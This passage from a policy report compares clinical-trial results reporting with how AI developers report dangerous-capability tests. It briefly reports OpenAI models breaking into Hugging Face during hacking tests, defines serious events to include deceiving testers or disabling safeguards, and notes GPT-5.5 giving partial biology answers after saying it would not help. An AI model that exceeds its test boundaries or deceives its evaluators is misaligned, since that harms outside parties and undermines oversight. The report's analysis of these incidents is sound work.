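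The reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. But at least one of the gaps seems to have lasted into late 2026, since Zvi Mowshowitz could not tell from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card what would have changed Anthropic's verdict.

### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two groups of academics have designed reporting forms for AI tests in general, not just tests of dangerous capabilities. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short card to accompany a model. For every test, the card lists the benchmark, the scoring rule, the score and the prompt style. The card for OLMo 2, an open model, records a score of 85.1 on a set of school maths problems after the model had seen eight worked examples. If the card left out the examples, someone who tested the model without them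 might get a lower score and not know why.

The boxes marked "N.A." are the most useful part of the cards, because a reader of an ordinary report might not notice that a whole subject was missing. The OLMo 2 card gives a safety score but has "N.A." for the scoring rule behind it and for risk assessment by third parties. A card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has "N.A." in every safety box.

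"N.A." could mean that the developer never ran a test, ran it and kept the result private, or thought it irrelevant. In the trial registry, a sponsor that enters "NA" for an outcome must explain why the data are not available. An AI form could copy this rule with almost no extra work, and it would stop a company from entering "N.A." both for a test it never ran and for a poor score it wants to hide.

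*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically gathers published results and puts them in a common format. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5 per cent of the entries, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt or the limit on answer length. On the median benchmark, the public documentation filled 10.7 per cent of the fields in the system's format. When two organisations reported scores on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases.

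Some of these gaps reflect the automatic data collection, which can miss a setting that a developer published in a footnote. Most of the results are also from ordinary benchmarks, not safety tests. But where a developer and an outside group had both reported on a model, the outside groups had filled in 16.6 per cent of the settings and the developers none.

The system also records exactly which test a score belongs to. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the maths benchmark MATH refers to the advanced questions in a 500-question version, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. These details work much like the title, metric and time point of a trial outcome. They prevent a company from quoting an easy subset under the name of the whole test.

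Reuel and colleagues automated the work because they doubt that developers will fill in forms by hand. They note that developers have never widely adopted this kind of documentation and that it duplicates work on model cards. They are probably right about voluntary forms, but trial sponsors fill in a longer form because the law requires it.

### A form for dangerous-capability tests

Most of the trial fields have a counterpart in AI testing. The table below pairs them, and its last column covers one published test, OpenAI's use of the Virology Capabilities Test in its April 2025 report on o3. The entries in that column draw on the findings of Reed and colleagues.

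| Trial field | Equivalent for an AI test | o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Arms, and what each received | Models and human groups compared, with model versions, safeguards, prompts and tools | o3, the earlier o1 and human experts; no full account of prompts and tools |
| Outcome measure and metric | Ability tested, question format and scoring rule | Finding faults in laboratory procedures; one correct answer per question |
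| People analysed, and reasons for exclusions | Questions used, and any questions or runs left out | Early version of the test with slightly different questions |
| Value in each arm | Score for each model and human group | 59% for both models; human score included |
| Spread or precision | Confidence interval and number of runs | No confidence interval |
| Adverse events | Harmful behaviour during the test, whether or not the test was looking for it | Little scope in a question-and-answer test |
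| Protocol and analysis plan | Dated plan, with the results that would change the verdict | No concrete result that would have changed it |
| Limitations | Ways the test might understate the model's ability | No warning that the answer format might hide a difference |

Even this short form would have helped a reader of the o3 report. The two identical scores look much less conclusive when the confidence interval field is blank and another field shows that the test used an early version of the questions.

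STREAM has no counterpart to the adverse events row. That makes sense for benchmarks, where a model only answers questions, but not for tests in which a model can act on computer systems. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were being tested for hacking ability. Nobody had set out to measure the attack itself, so a form that covered only prespecified outcomes would have had no place for it. In a clinical trial, a comparable event goes in the table of serious adverse events regardless of the study's purpose.

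An AI version would need its own definition of a serious event, which might include any access to a system outside the test and any attempt to deceive the testers or disable a safeguard. Developers would list every serious event, and less serious ones above a set frequency. They would also have to say how they looked for these events, because a company that reads only a few of its transcripts will find fewer than one that searches them all, just as a trial finds fewer side effects if it doesn't use a questionnaire to ask about them.

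The field for investigators' contracts would also apply to AI tests. Outside laboratories often test models under agreements with the developer. A form could require the developer to state whether those agreements let the laboratory publish its own account, even if it disagrees with the company's.

Filling in such a form would take some work, but less than running the tests. STREAM comes with a three-page template, and in its sample answers a few sentences were enough for many criteria. A developer should already know details such as how many questions it used and who graded the answers.

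### Complete forms for poor tests

A company can complete every required field for a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are highly flawed, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Trial reporting laws have the same limit, since a sponsor can fully report a trial that was too small to detect a harm.

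Critics could go further and argue that a completed form makes a weak test look rigorous. Suppose Northfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, tests its model on 200 textbook biology questions and reports the number of questions, the format, the score, the confidence interval and the number of runs. The model does badly, perhaps because Northfield gave it a poor prompt, and Northfield concludes that the model is safe. Everything in the report is accurate, but a minister or journalist may find a full page of figures more reassuring than a single vague sentence.

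But the same page lets a specialist see what is wrong with the test. A biologist who reads the example question will notice that it comes from a textbook and has little to do with laboratory skill. An AI researcher who reads the prompt will notice that it is poor and try a better one. With only the vague sentence, they could only ask for more detail. The argument does depend on specialists reading the reports, and a form helps them by putting the same facts in the same place each time.

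Reporting requirements are only as useful as the fields that expose a poor test, and developers have tended to leave those fields blank. A confidence interval shows how precise a score is but not whether the questions were too easy, which an example question or a full account of the prompts can reveal. If a law adopted the STREAM reporting standard and set a pass mark for the total score, a developer could omit the example questions, the elicitation methods and the results that would have changed its conclusion, and still pass on the other fields. It would be better to make those three compulsory, with an attestation where publishing them would be dangerous, and to accept a shorter form for the rest.

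## Review of submissions before publication

A sponsor can fill in every required field and still enter an impossible result. In 2017 one sponsor reported that patients' sleep had changed by an average of 87 hours a night, because it had measured sleep in minutes but entered the unit as hours. Staff at the National Library of Medicine, who check results submitted to the US trial registry, sent the entry back.

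### How the review works

The software that sponsors use to enter results runs some automatic checks. If a required item is missing, for example, it shows an error before the sponsor submits the entry.

After submission, library staff check the entry against published criteria. *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures* (2019), a set of slides from the library, describes two types of comment they send back. The sponsor must correct or address a "major" issue, while an "advisory" issue is only a suggestion for making the entry clearer. The sponsor has 25 days to deal with major issues in its results, and review repeats until none remain.

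In one example from the slides, a sponsor reported the "performance status" of a trial's 29 participants as 0 for five people, 1 for 23 and 2 for one, without saying what the numbers meant. A reader could not have told whether most of these patients were nearly well or seriously ill. After the reviewer's comment, the sponsor explained that the scale runs from 0 (fully active) to 4 (completely disabled).

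The library previously published results only after they passed review, so sponsors that were slow to fix their mistakes delayed publication. The Final Rule requires the NIH to post results within 30 days of submission, even if the review is unfinished. The library planned to start in January 2020, for trials that began on or after 18 January 2017. An entry that has not yet passed review carries a general notice and a short comment next to each doubtful item. Only the sponsor sees the more detailed comments. The public can still open earlier versions of the entry after the sponsor corrects it.

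Suppose Ashdown, the invented antidepressant company from the previous section, submits its results on 1 March and receives comments on 20 March. The registry must post the results with the notice by 31 March. Ashdown has until 14 April to respond to the comments.

Most sponsors seem to respond promptly when a record fails review. *Responsible Party Adherence to Final Rule Regulations* covers 1,114 such records, and sponsors resubmitted 83 per cent of them within 15 days, the deadline for correcting registration entries.

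### What reviewers look for

The library publishes its criteria so that sponsors can check their own entries. *ClinicalTrials.gov Results Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018) requires numbers to be plausible and agree with each other. If 150 people started in one arm, the sponsor cannot report an outcome for 170 without a valid explanation. Each measure must make sense without information from elsewhere in the entry. Titles should be neutral where possible, such as "Change in Systolic Blood Pressure" rather than "Decrease in Systolic Blood Pressure". Sponsors cannot submit a written conclusion in place of data.

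Dobbins, Cox and colleagues, in *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*, counted the most common problems in 215 submissions from the summer of 2015. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Major issue | Share of submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid or inconsistent unit | 40% | The description gives minutes and the unit field gives hours |
| Too little information about a scale | 26% | An average score of 10, with no maximum |
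| Internal inconsistency | 24% | More people analysed than took part |
| Written results or conclusions | 22% | "The drug worked well" in a text box |
| Unclear measure | 20% | "Patients with a response", with no definition of a response |

All five researchers worked for ClinicalTrials.gov, and the second reviewer could see the first's comments, so the two did not judge the entries independently. But most of these faults are easy to recognise, and In Vivo's *Pharma Told To Get It Right First Time On Clinical Trial Data* gives a similar list for 2017 and early 2018.

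Correcting an entry can take several attempts. In June 2018 a company reported average scores of about 30 on a depression scale that ran from 1 to 7. The library returned the entry. In August the company described the scale more fully and changed its range to 0 to 6, but reported the same averages. The library rejected the entry again. Its reviewers could see that the scores were impossible, but they had to rely on the company to find the correct ones.

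### How many entries pass the first time

Most submissions fail their first review. Between May 2017 and September 2018, 31 per cent of results from companies passed the first time (862 of 2,780), compared with 17 per cent from universities and other non-industry sponsors (582 of 3,486). In the 2015 study, 240 of 358 first submissions had a major issue. Companies probably do better because many have staff who report results regularly, while a university researcher may do it once every few years.

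Many of the faults were missing explanations, so these rates do not mean that most sponsors submitted false data. They do suggest that without review, many published entries would have been hard to interpret.

Companies can improve when they learn how often their submissions fail. In May 2018, GlaxoSmithKline staff were surprised to hear that only 28.9 per cent of the company's 470 submissions since January 2017 had passed first time. The company changed its procedures and began giving its senior board quarterly updates. Between mid-May and early September, 61 per cent of 75 submissions passed, according to In Vivo. This evidence covers one company over a few months, but the library had given it only its error rate and some advice.

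Sponsors have also become more precise about what they plan to measure. The library sorts outcome measures into four levels of detail. At the lowest level, a sponsor names only a subject, such as depression. At the second, it also names a rating scale. At the third, it adds how it will use the scale for each patient, such as the change in score after eight weeks. At the highest, it also says how it will combine the patients' results, for instance as an average or as the share whose score halved.

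The National Library of Medicine's *Outcome Measures and Statistical Analyses* (2024) shows that the share of sampled primary outcomes at the highest level of detail rose from 13 per cent in a 2011 analysis to 45 per cent in a 2017 one, while the share that named only a subject fell from 36 per cent to zero. Each analysis covered only about 100 outcomes. Reviewers' comments may have contributed to the improvement, as may journals' registration rules.

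### What the review cannot find

The library states in its criteria that the review does not assess a trial's design or analysis and cannot ensure that the information is "truthful and non-misleading". If a clerk at Ashdown typed 12.0 instead of 10.0 as the average improvement on the drug, a reviewer would have no reason to question it, because the number is possible and the unit is correct. A reviewer also would not tell Ashdown that its trial was too small.

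The FDA's review of a drug application is much more thorough. Its reviewers can use data on individual patients to redo the company's calculations, so they would probably catch the clerk's mistake. They also judge whether the trials were well designed and whether the drug is safe and effective. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Comparing ClinicalTrials.gov and FDA review for accuracy and completeness* (2016) reported that researchers from Dartmouth and the library tested the accuracy of posted results by comparing them with the FDA's reviews.

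An auditor checks a company's claims against its underlying records. In Ashdown's case, the auditor could visit the clinics and compare patients' files with the company's database. This could reveal that a clinic had invented patients, which the results form and the company's calculations might not show.

The library's review is shallower, but it takes little enough work to cover every trial whose sponsor submits results, including trials of products that are never submitted to the FDA for approval. An FDA spokesman quoted in CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance* called the library's check a "routine limited quality control review". By June 2017 the database held results for nearly 27,000 studies.

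### A reviewer's comment on a system card

AI developers face no equivalent check. Under California's SB 53, a developer publishes its transparency report on its own website, and no official has to review it first. The attorney general can later act against a misleading statement, but a lawsuit is poorly suited to correcting small omissions, such as a missing unit of measurement.

A reviewer would question the claim in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. If the library's criteria applied, the comment might read:

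> Major issue: Readers need more information to interpret this measure. Please state what you mean by the pace of development and how you measured it (for example, experiments completed per month). Please also explain how you estimated what the pace would have been without AI, and give your estimate of the increase, with a range. Please state how long a doubling must last to count as sustained, and which months your estimate covers. Advisory issue: Consider saying who made the estimate and whether they work for the company.

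The card might explain some of this in another chapter, but the library's criteria would still require the explanation alongside the claim. Readers need the missing details to judge whether the claim conflicts with METR's later estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic, because Anthropic and METR may have measured different things.

Northfield, the invented AI developer, might answer such a comment like this:

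> We asked 60 research staff how many experiments they completed each month and how many they would have completed without AI. By their estimates, from June to August 2026 they completed 1.6 times as many as they would have without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 1.9). Our threshold is a ratio of 2.0 for three months in a row.

Because of the reviewer's comment, an expert could now object that staff may be poor judges of how they would have done without AI. The reviewer could not make that objection because it concerns the quality of the method.

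This kind of review need not delay a release. The developer could publish its summary on the day it releases the model and send a copy to a state office. If the office found a major issue, it could post a notice and give the developer 25 days to respond. New York's new AI office might be able to set this up by adopting rules.

The library's reviewers also depend on a standard form, which puts the number of participants in a known place and lets software catch empty fields. A reviewer of Google's 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon would first have to find the scores. Review of AI summaries would therefore work much better if the law also set required fields.

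Readers might mistake a completed review for a government endorsement of the model. The library's draft notice for unfinished entries states that staff "do not verify the scientific validity or relevance of the submitted information". An AI office would need to say the same, even more prominently, because people may use the summary to decide whether a model is safe.

### Auditors and verification bodies

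California has put more effort into regulating auditors than into reviewing summaries. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state approve some of them as independent verification organisations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry should not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

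Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. According to Mondaq, from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only measures what a model can do might fall outside the definition.

Registered auditors must be independent. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Their report must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The report could therefore show where a company departed from its framework, but Mondaq lists no duty to publish it.

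SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq notes that the phrase is unclear, though a court might count the audit in the company's favour. The incentive is probably weakest for a company that expects a bad result.

Illinois's SB 315 is stricter, requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. If the final law kept the bill's requirement for a public summary of the findings, auditors would face the same problem of how long and detailed to make the summary.

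Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public disclosure alone cannot establish whether the most advanced AI companies are safe. Some important details have to stay confidential, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. A review like the library's could help with unclear test conditions, but it could not find a test that a company had left out, while an auditor with access to the company's records might find it.

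They propose four levels of assurance and recommend level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more access to confidential information and a wider look at how the company manages risk. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

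The proposal also includes safeguards against companies choosing lenient auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and could gain business from an audit requirement. Their account of the weaknesses in current practice is still persuasive because it matches what Carro and colleagues found in system cards.

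Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois could be out of date within weeks if the developer updated its model, whereas the results of a completed drug trial do not change when the company starts another trial.

### Evaluators who publish their own findings

An outside laboratory can also publish its findings, so that readers do not have to rely on the developer's account. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, did this after testing two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. OpenAI's filter for biological content was off during the tests. The later version scored 52.0 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. SecureBio also reported the margin of error, the number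 of questions and how often the model refused to answer.

SecureBio also reported that in a set of protein design tasks, the model often said it would not help and then gave part of the answer. A single score would not have shown this. A developer that counted those replies as refusals would make its safeguards look stronger than they were.

According to the report, three biologists spent about 22 hours talking with the models, and SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. It was therefore uncertain how well the safeguards would hold up. A library reviewer could have asked for most of the facts in the report, but only someone with access to the model could have discovered that its refusals were incomplete.

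Outside evaluation depends on the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through private contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator that needs access to the next model may hesitate to criticise the current one. A law could reduce that pressure by giving evaluators the right to publish, with dangerous details redacted.

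## Lay summaries under European law

European law requires two summaries of each drug trial, one for specialists and one for laypeople. The US Final Rule requires no narrative summary, so a patient who looks up Ashdown's antidepressant trial on ClinicalTrials.gov finds tables of scores and standard deviations. A reader without scientific training would get little from such an entry, or from SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5.

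### The two summaries

Article 37 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation (Regulation 536/2014), which took effect in 2022, requires sponsors to submit a summary of a trial's results within a year of its end, whatever the outcome. They must also submit a second summary that laypeople can understand. Both go into the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), an EU database maintained by the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

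The deadline is six months for trials that include children, according to EMA's *CTIS public portal* (2024). Both summaries usually become public as soon as the sponsor submits them. For "Category 1" trials in adults, which are mostly phase 1 studies, they become public 30 months after the trial ends.

Suppose Ashdown finishes its eight-week assessments on 30 June 2024 and then watches patients for side effects until 31 December. The US deadline runs from the June date, so results are due by 30 June 2025. The European deadline for summaries runs from the December date and would be 31 December 2025 if the patients were adults. Because they are adolescents, it is also 30 June 2025.

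A sponsor can take longer for scientific reasons, but only if it explains why in its protocol and states when it will submit the results. This is stricter than the American system of certified delays, since the sponsor has to ask for the extra time before it knows whether the results are good. A company that applies to sell the drug must also submit the clinical study report, which contains the full data and analysis, within 30 days of the end of the approval process, so the most detailed document becomes public too. Under the EU's AI code, by contrast, the full Model Report goes only to the AI Office.

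Annex IV, *Content of the summary of the results of the clinical trial* (2014), sets out what the technical summary must contain. Much of it matches the American form, including participants, outcomes, statistical analyses and adverse events. It also covers the number of people screened for the trial and the trial's limitations, including possible sources of bias, both of which US sponsors can leave out. The sponsor must declare that the information is accurate.

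Annex V, *Content of the summary of the results of the clinical trial for laypersons*, has ten headings. The first five cover the trial's identification, its sponsor, its purpose, the people who took part and the medicines used. The others cover adverse reactions, the overall results, comments on the outcome, any follow-up trials and where to find more information.

Under the annexes, the technical summary covers all adverse events, whatever their cause, while the lay summary covers only adverse reactions, events that someone has judged the drug may have caused. Nine of Ashdown's patients on the drug had a serious adverse event, compared with two on placebo. If its investigators attributed only three of the nine to the drug, the lay summary could report three. This keeps unrelated events, such as car crashes, out of a list of side effects, but it also brings back the company's own judgement,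 which the rule on adverse events was meant to exclude. A reader would have to open the technical summary to discover the difference.

### Advice on plain language

The law gives little guidance on writing for laypeople. The main advice is in *Summaries of Clinical Trial Results for Laypersons* (2018), a non-binding document from the EU expert group on clinical trials. It recommends text that a 12-year-old could normally follow, with short sentences, everyday words ("high blood pressure", not "hypertension") and no promotional language. It also advises sponsors to provide the summary in the local language of every EU country where the trial took place and, where feasible, to test it on a few readers.

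The group recommends absolute figures, such as "5 out of 100 people (5%)", over relative risks or odds ratios. It also prefers whole numbers to decimals where they cause no confusion. That condition matters for Ashdown's result, in which patients improved by 10.0 points on the drug and 9.4 on placebo. Rounding to whole numbers would widen the gap from 0.6 points to 1.

The expert group suggests checking drafts with a readability formula such as the Flesch-Kincaid test, which gives the American school grade needed to understand a text. The target is the sixth grade, or about age 11 to 12. The formula multiplies the average number of words per sentence by 0.39 and the average number of syllables per word by 11.8, adds the two results and subtracts 15.59. An AI developer could write "We did the test. The model was fine." Those eight words contain nine syllables and score below zero, easier than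 any school grade, but the reader learns almost nothing. The group similarly warns that many simple sentences together may explain little.

Simplifying can also introduce mistakes, as some of the group's own sample sentences show. In one example, half the patients on a drug had less knee pain, compared with a quarter in the other group. The suggested conclusion is that fewer people on the drug had knee pain, but patients whose pain lessened may still have had some.

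A more serious problem is that the group suggests describing differences that are not statistically significant as "likely to be by chance". A non-significant result means that the data cannot rule out chance, which is a weaker claim.

This mistake would matter more in a danger test than in most drug trials. In the invented Northfield study, people using the AI model were nearly twice as likely to write a workable plan as those using internet search, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under the suggested wording, Northfield would tell the public that the difference was probably due to chance. An accurate and equally readable statement would be "The study was too small to tell whether the model helped."

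In 2021 the European Commission's Clinical Trials Expert Group adopted a much longer guide, whose 85 pages cover the whole process from planning to translation and distribution (Oakes, 2021, *New guide to clinical trial lay summaries available for EU sponsors*). Following such advice takes practice. Doralt, Keohane and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Development of Plain Language Summaries of Clinical Trial Results*, reported that staff at their company, part of the drug maker Takeda, were used to highly technical language and went through a learning curve.

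### What sponsors have posted

*Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, the first study of compliance with the new law, found that results were due for 234 trials. Sponsors had reported 116 of them on time (50 per cent) and 20 late (9 per cent), and had published no substantive results for the other 98 (42 per cent). Bruckner led the study and founded TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting.

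Some of the failures involved the lay summary alone. Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight* lists trials with a technical summary but no lay one among the types of non-compliance. Citeline sells compliance services to drug companies, so it has a reason to make the problem sound urgent, but it also points out that the researchers checked only two of 24 legally required items, the number of participants and the results for every primary outcome. This makes the study's figures look too favourable, since an unreadable lay summary would not have affected a trial's rating.

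Even this light check found 47 supposed results documents that lacked one or both items. In some cases the team could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Sponsors upload their summaries as PDF files, and CTIS does not check the content. The older European database, EudraCT, used a structured format for technical results. EMA plans to return to structured figures but has not said when it will do so or whether anyone will check the data.

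European law requires more content than US law in some respects, but a sponsor can still upload an empty document. Reviewers at the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the American registry, would return such an entry. Summaries of AI risk assessments under California's SB 53 are closer to the European case because nobody reviews them before publication.

On 15 June 2026 Health Action International (2026) and other health groups wrote to EMA's management board about the missing summaries, arguing that these were legal obligations and "not voluntary transparency aspirations". EMA replied on 2 July in its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). Sponsors would get email reminders, national regulators could now track late results in their own countries, and quarterly reports would count the trials with summaries by the end of 2026. The letter also described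 monitoring as a shared responsibility of the member states, the European Commission and EMA. That may be accurate, but it leaves no single body accountable for missing summaries.

The 234 trials were the first to fall due. CTIS lists more than 8,400 trials, most of them unfinished or only recently completed, and compliance could improve as sponsors get used to the system. Few sponsors published lay summaries before the law took effect. Research cited in *Approaches to sharing trial results with adult patients and the public* (Choudhury, Albury and colleagues, 2026) showed that only 14 per cent of European trials from January 2017 to June 2020 had a public plain-language summary. Even those were hard to find with a search engine.

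### What readers understand and want

Posting a lay summary does not ensure that laypeople can read it. Choudhury and colleagues also cite a sample of trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research and published between 2016 and 2021, in which over 85 per cent of the summaries that participants received were difficult to read. That sample is British and predates the new rules, so it is better evidence of researchers' habits than of the effect of European law.

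Raynor et al. tested a sample summary on readers while the EU guidance was still in preparation. The summary described a 2001 trial of montelukast, a drug for hay fever, under plain headings instead of the legal ones in Annex V. Readers welcomed the clear language, whatever their reading ability, but they tended to miss that a single trial is only part of the evidence about a drug. Someone who reads one AI test result could similarly conclude that the model is safe in general.

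Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 15 trial researchers and 14 patients and members of the public, then held three focus groups. Everyone agreed that sponsors should share bad results as well as good ones. Participants broadly agreed that a summary should cover why the trial took place, what it found, possible harms, what the results mean and what happens next. They disagreed about how much detail to include, and the researchers concluded that a short core with optional extras would work best.

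Annex V already covers most of that core, though it starts with protocol numbers and contact details, which nobody in the study seems to have been eager to see. The interviewees were nearly all from the UK, and many of the patients and members of the public had advised on research before. People with no interest in trials might want less information. Still, the interviews suggest that results rarely reach participants. Of the six people in the second group who had taken part in research, only one had received the results directly.

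Some researchers doubt that plain-language summaries help as much as supporters hope. *Jargon and Readability in Plain Language Summaries of Health Research* notes that trial participants often misunderstand their trial's risks and benefits, even though researchers must explain these to them. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns consent before a trial rather than summaries afterwards, but it is a reason to test a summary on readers before relying on it.

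### The British rules of 2026

The UK, which is outside the EU, chose a different way to reach laypeople. New regulations came into force on 28 April 2026. Collett (2026), in *Clinical trials regulations*, a post for the Health Research Authority (HRA), sets out three duties for sponsors of drug trials:

- register the trial before the first participant consents or within 90 days of its approval, whichever comes first
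- publish a summary of the results in the same registry within 12 months of the trial's end worldwide
- offer participants a lay summary, or offer it to the person who consented for them, such as a parent

Phase 1 trials with only healthy volunteers automatically get a 30-month deferral, according to the HRA's *Publishing trial results*, and sponsors of other trials can ask for a deferral or waiver.

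British sponsors must offer the lay summary to trial participants, while the European summary is a public document. The British rule makes participants more likely to hear about the results, since they do not have to search a database. But under it, patients who are considering the drug and were not in the trial have no right to the lay summary.

Before the new law, UK sponsors shared trial results with participants more often than with the public. Sponsors told the HRA that they had shared results with participants, or were doing so, for 52 per cent of trials that finished in 2023. They had not done so for 24 per cent, and the status of the rest was unknown. HRA's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) reports that for two thirds of the trials, sponsors had not published the results or had not told the regulator that they had.

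The European approach suits AI better, because many tests of AI models have no human participants to inform and the public has the most at stake.

### One document for two kinds of reader

SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois require summaries but do not specify the intended reader. The public version of the EU Model Report is a shortened technical document, and shortening a document does not make it easier to understand. Northfield's summary was one sentence long, but it referred to "the threshold in Northfield's framework," which someone who had not read the framework would not understand.

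A specialist reading a test result wants the confidence interval, the prompts and the number of runs, and will distrust a report that omits them. A layperson needs to know what the test measured and whether the result is worrying, and will probably stop reading after a few unexplained terms. A document for both has to explain every term. That is manageable for a single study, as Northfield's page-long summary showed, but a system card may cover dozens of studies, which would make the document too long for either reader.

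Developers could object that they might make mistakes in a lay summary, and critics that companies might use it to reassure people. Both risks are real, so European law also requires a technical summary, which a journalist or scientist can compare with the lay one. A lay summary would be worse than none if it became the only thing a company published.

### An AI test under the ten headings

The table below rewrites results from SecureBio's April 2026 tests of GPT-5.5 under the headings of Annex V. The last column shows how well each heading fits an AI test.

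| Annex V heading | Lay summary of the GPT-5.5 tests | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial identification | Tests of GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology, April 2026. | Title only. No public register gives AI tests a number. |
| 2. Sponsor and contact details | OpenAI made the AI model. SecureBio, a separate organisation, tested it. | Yes, but readers need both names. |
| 3. General information | SecureBio tested the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, before its release. The main test shows how well AI can spot mistakes in laboratory work on viruses. This skill is useful in medicine, but people could also misuse it. | Yes, though the place hardly matters. |
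| 4. Population | The AI model answered the questions. Human experts had taken the main test too, which allows a comparison. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the models. | None for the model's age group, gender or country. The heading fits studies in which people use the model. |
| 5. Medicines used | Two early versions of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's filter for biology content switched off. The version that people can use may behave differently. | Yes: model versions and safeguards. |
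| 6. Adverse reactions and their frequency | In tasks about designing proteins, the model often said it would not help and then gave part of the answer. | Partial. Harmful behaviour is the nearest match, and "often" should be a count. |
| 7. Overall results | The later version got about 52 out of 100 marks on the main test. No human expert who had taken the test did as well. | Yes |
| 8. Comments on the outcome | The model knows a lot about solving laboratory problems. The test does not show whether it could help someone make a weapon. SecureBio did not fully check whether a determined person could get around the safeguards. | Yes |
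| 9. Follow-up trials | OpenAI or SecureBio would say here whether they plan to test later versions. | Yes, and more important for AI because models change. |
| 10. More information | SecureBio's full report and OpenAI's system card. | Yes |

The seventh row shows that a lay summary needs context as well as simpler words. The comparison with experts shows readers that 52 out of 100 is a striking result. A company that left out that sentence would mislead readers even though the score was accurate, because 52 out of 100 sounds like a bare pass on a school exam.

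Annex V also has no heading for what the company decided after seeing the results. Drug trials can do without one because a regulator judges the results. An AI developer usually judges its own, so an AI lay summary would need an eleventh heading for the danger threshold, whether the model reached it, and which safeguards the company added before release.

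## Favourable wording in summaries

If a lay summary of an AI risk assessment had a section for the company's conclusion, the company would choose the wording. Medical researchers call wording "spin" when it makes a result look better than the data show without stating a false number. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* (Velde, van Heteren and colleagues, 2021) describes spin as reporting that is "more optimistic than the results justify".

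### Spin, false statements and missing data

In the trial run by Ashdown, the invented antidepressant company, patients improved by 10.0 points on the drug and 9.4 on placebo. If Ashdown wrote that the drug beat placebo by 6 points, the statement would be false, and if it left out the nine patients on the drug who had serious adverse events, data would be missing. It would be spin to write, "Teenagers taking our drug improved by an impressive 10 points." The number is correct, and the full table might be on the same page, but a reader would not guess from that sentence that the placebo group did almost as well.

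Spin may come from ignorance, unconscious bias or "wilful intent to deceive", according to the French epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues, quoted in *“Spin” in wound care research*. Intent matters under California's SB 53, because the good-faith exception to its ban on misleading statements would probably protect a company that sincerely believed an overly favourable reading of its own data.

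### How often it appears in trial reports

Boutron and colleagues made the first systematic count in 2010. Among 205 randomised trials published in December 2006, they found 72 whose primary outcome showed no statistically significant effect. Of those 72 articles, 49 (68 per cent) had spin in the abstract and 44 (61 per cent) in the main text. *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* adds that a third of the abstracts had a high level of spin in their conclusions, meaning roughly that the trial's researchers neither acknowledged the non-significant result nor expressed any doubt.

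Later counts are slightly lower. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 heart trials with non-significant main outcomes, of which 45 (48 per cent) had spin in the abstract's conclusion. A common method was to emphasise a significant effect on a secondary outcome or in a subgroup of patients.

Registering a trial does not prevent spin. In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials, 27 of 52 registered trials with non-significant results had spin in the abstract's conclusion (52 per cent), compared with 17 of 26 unregistered ones (65 per cent). With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance. Registration lets a careful reader see that the trial failed on its main outcome, but many doctors read only the abstract.

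In six of the 78 acupuncture trials, the researchers treated a non-significant difference between two treatments as proof that they worked equally well. This kind of spin was rare because most researchers want to show that a treatment works. An AI developer testing for danger usually hopes to find no effect, so this would be the most tempting kind of spin for the developer.

### Whether it changes readers' minds

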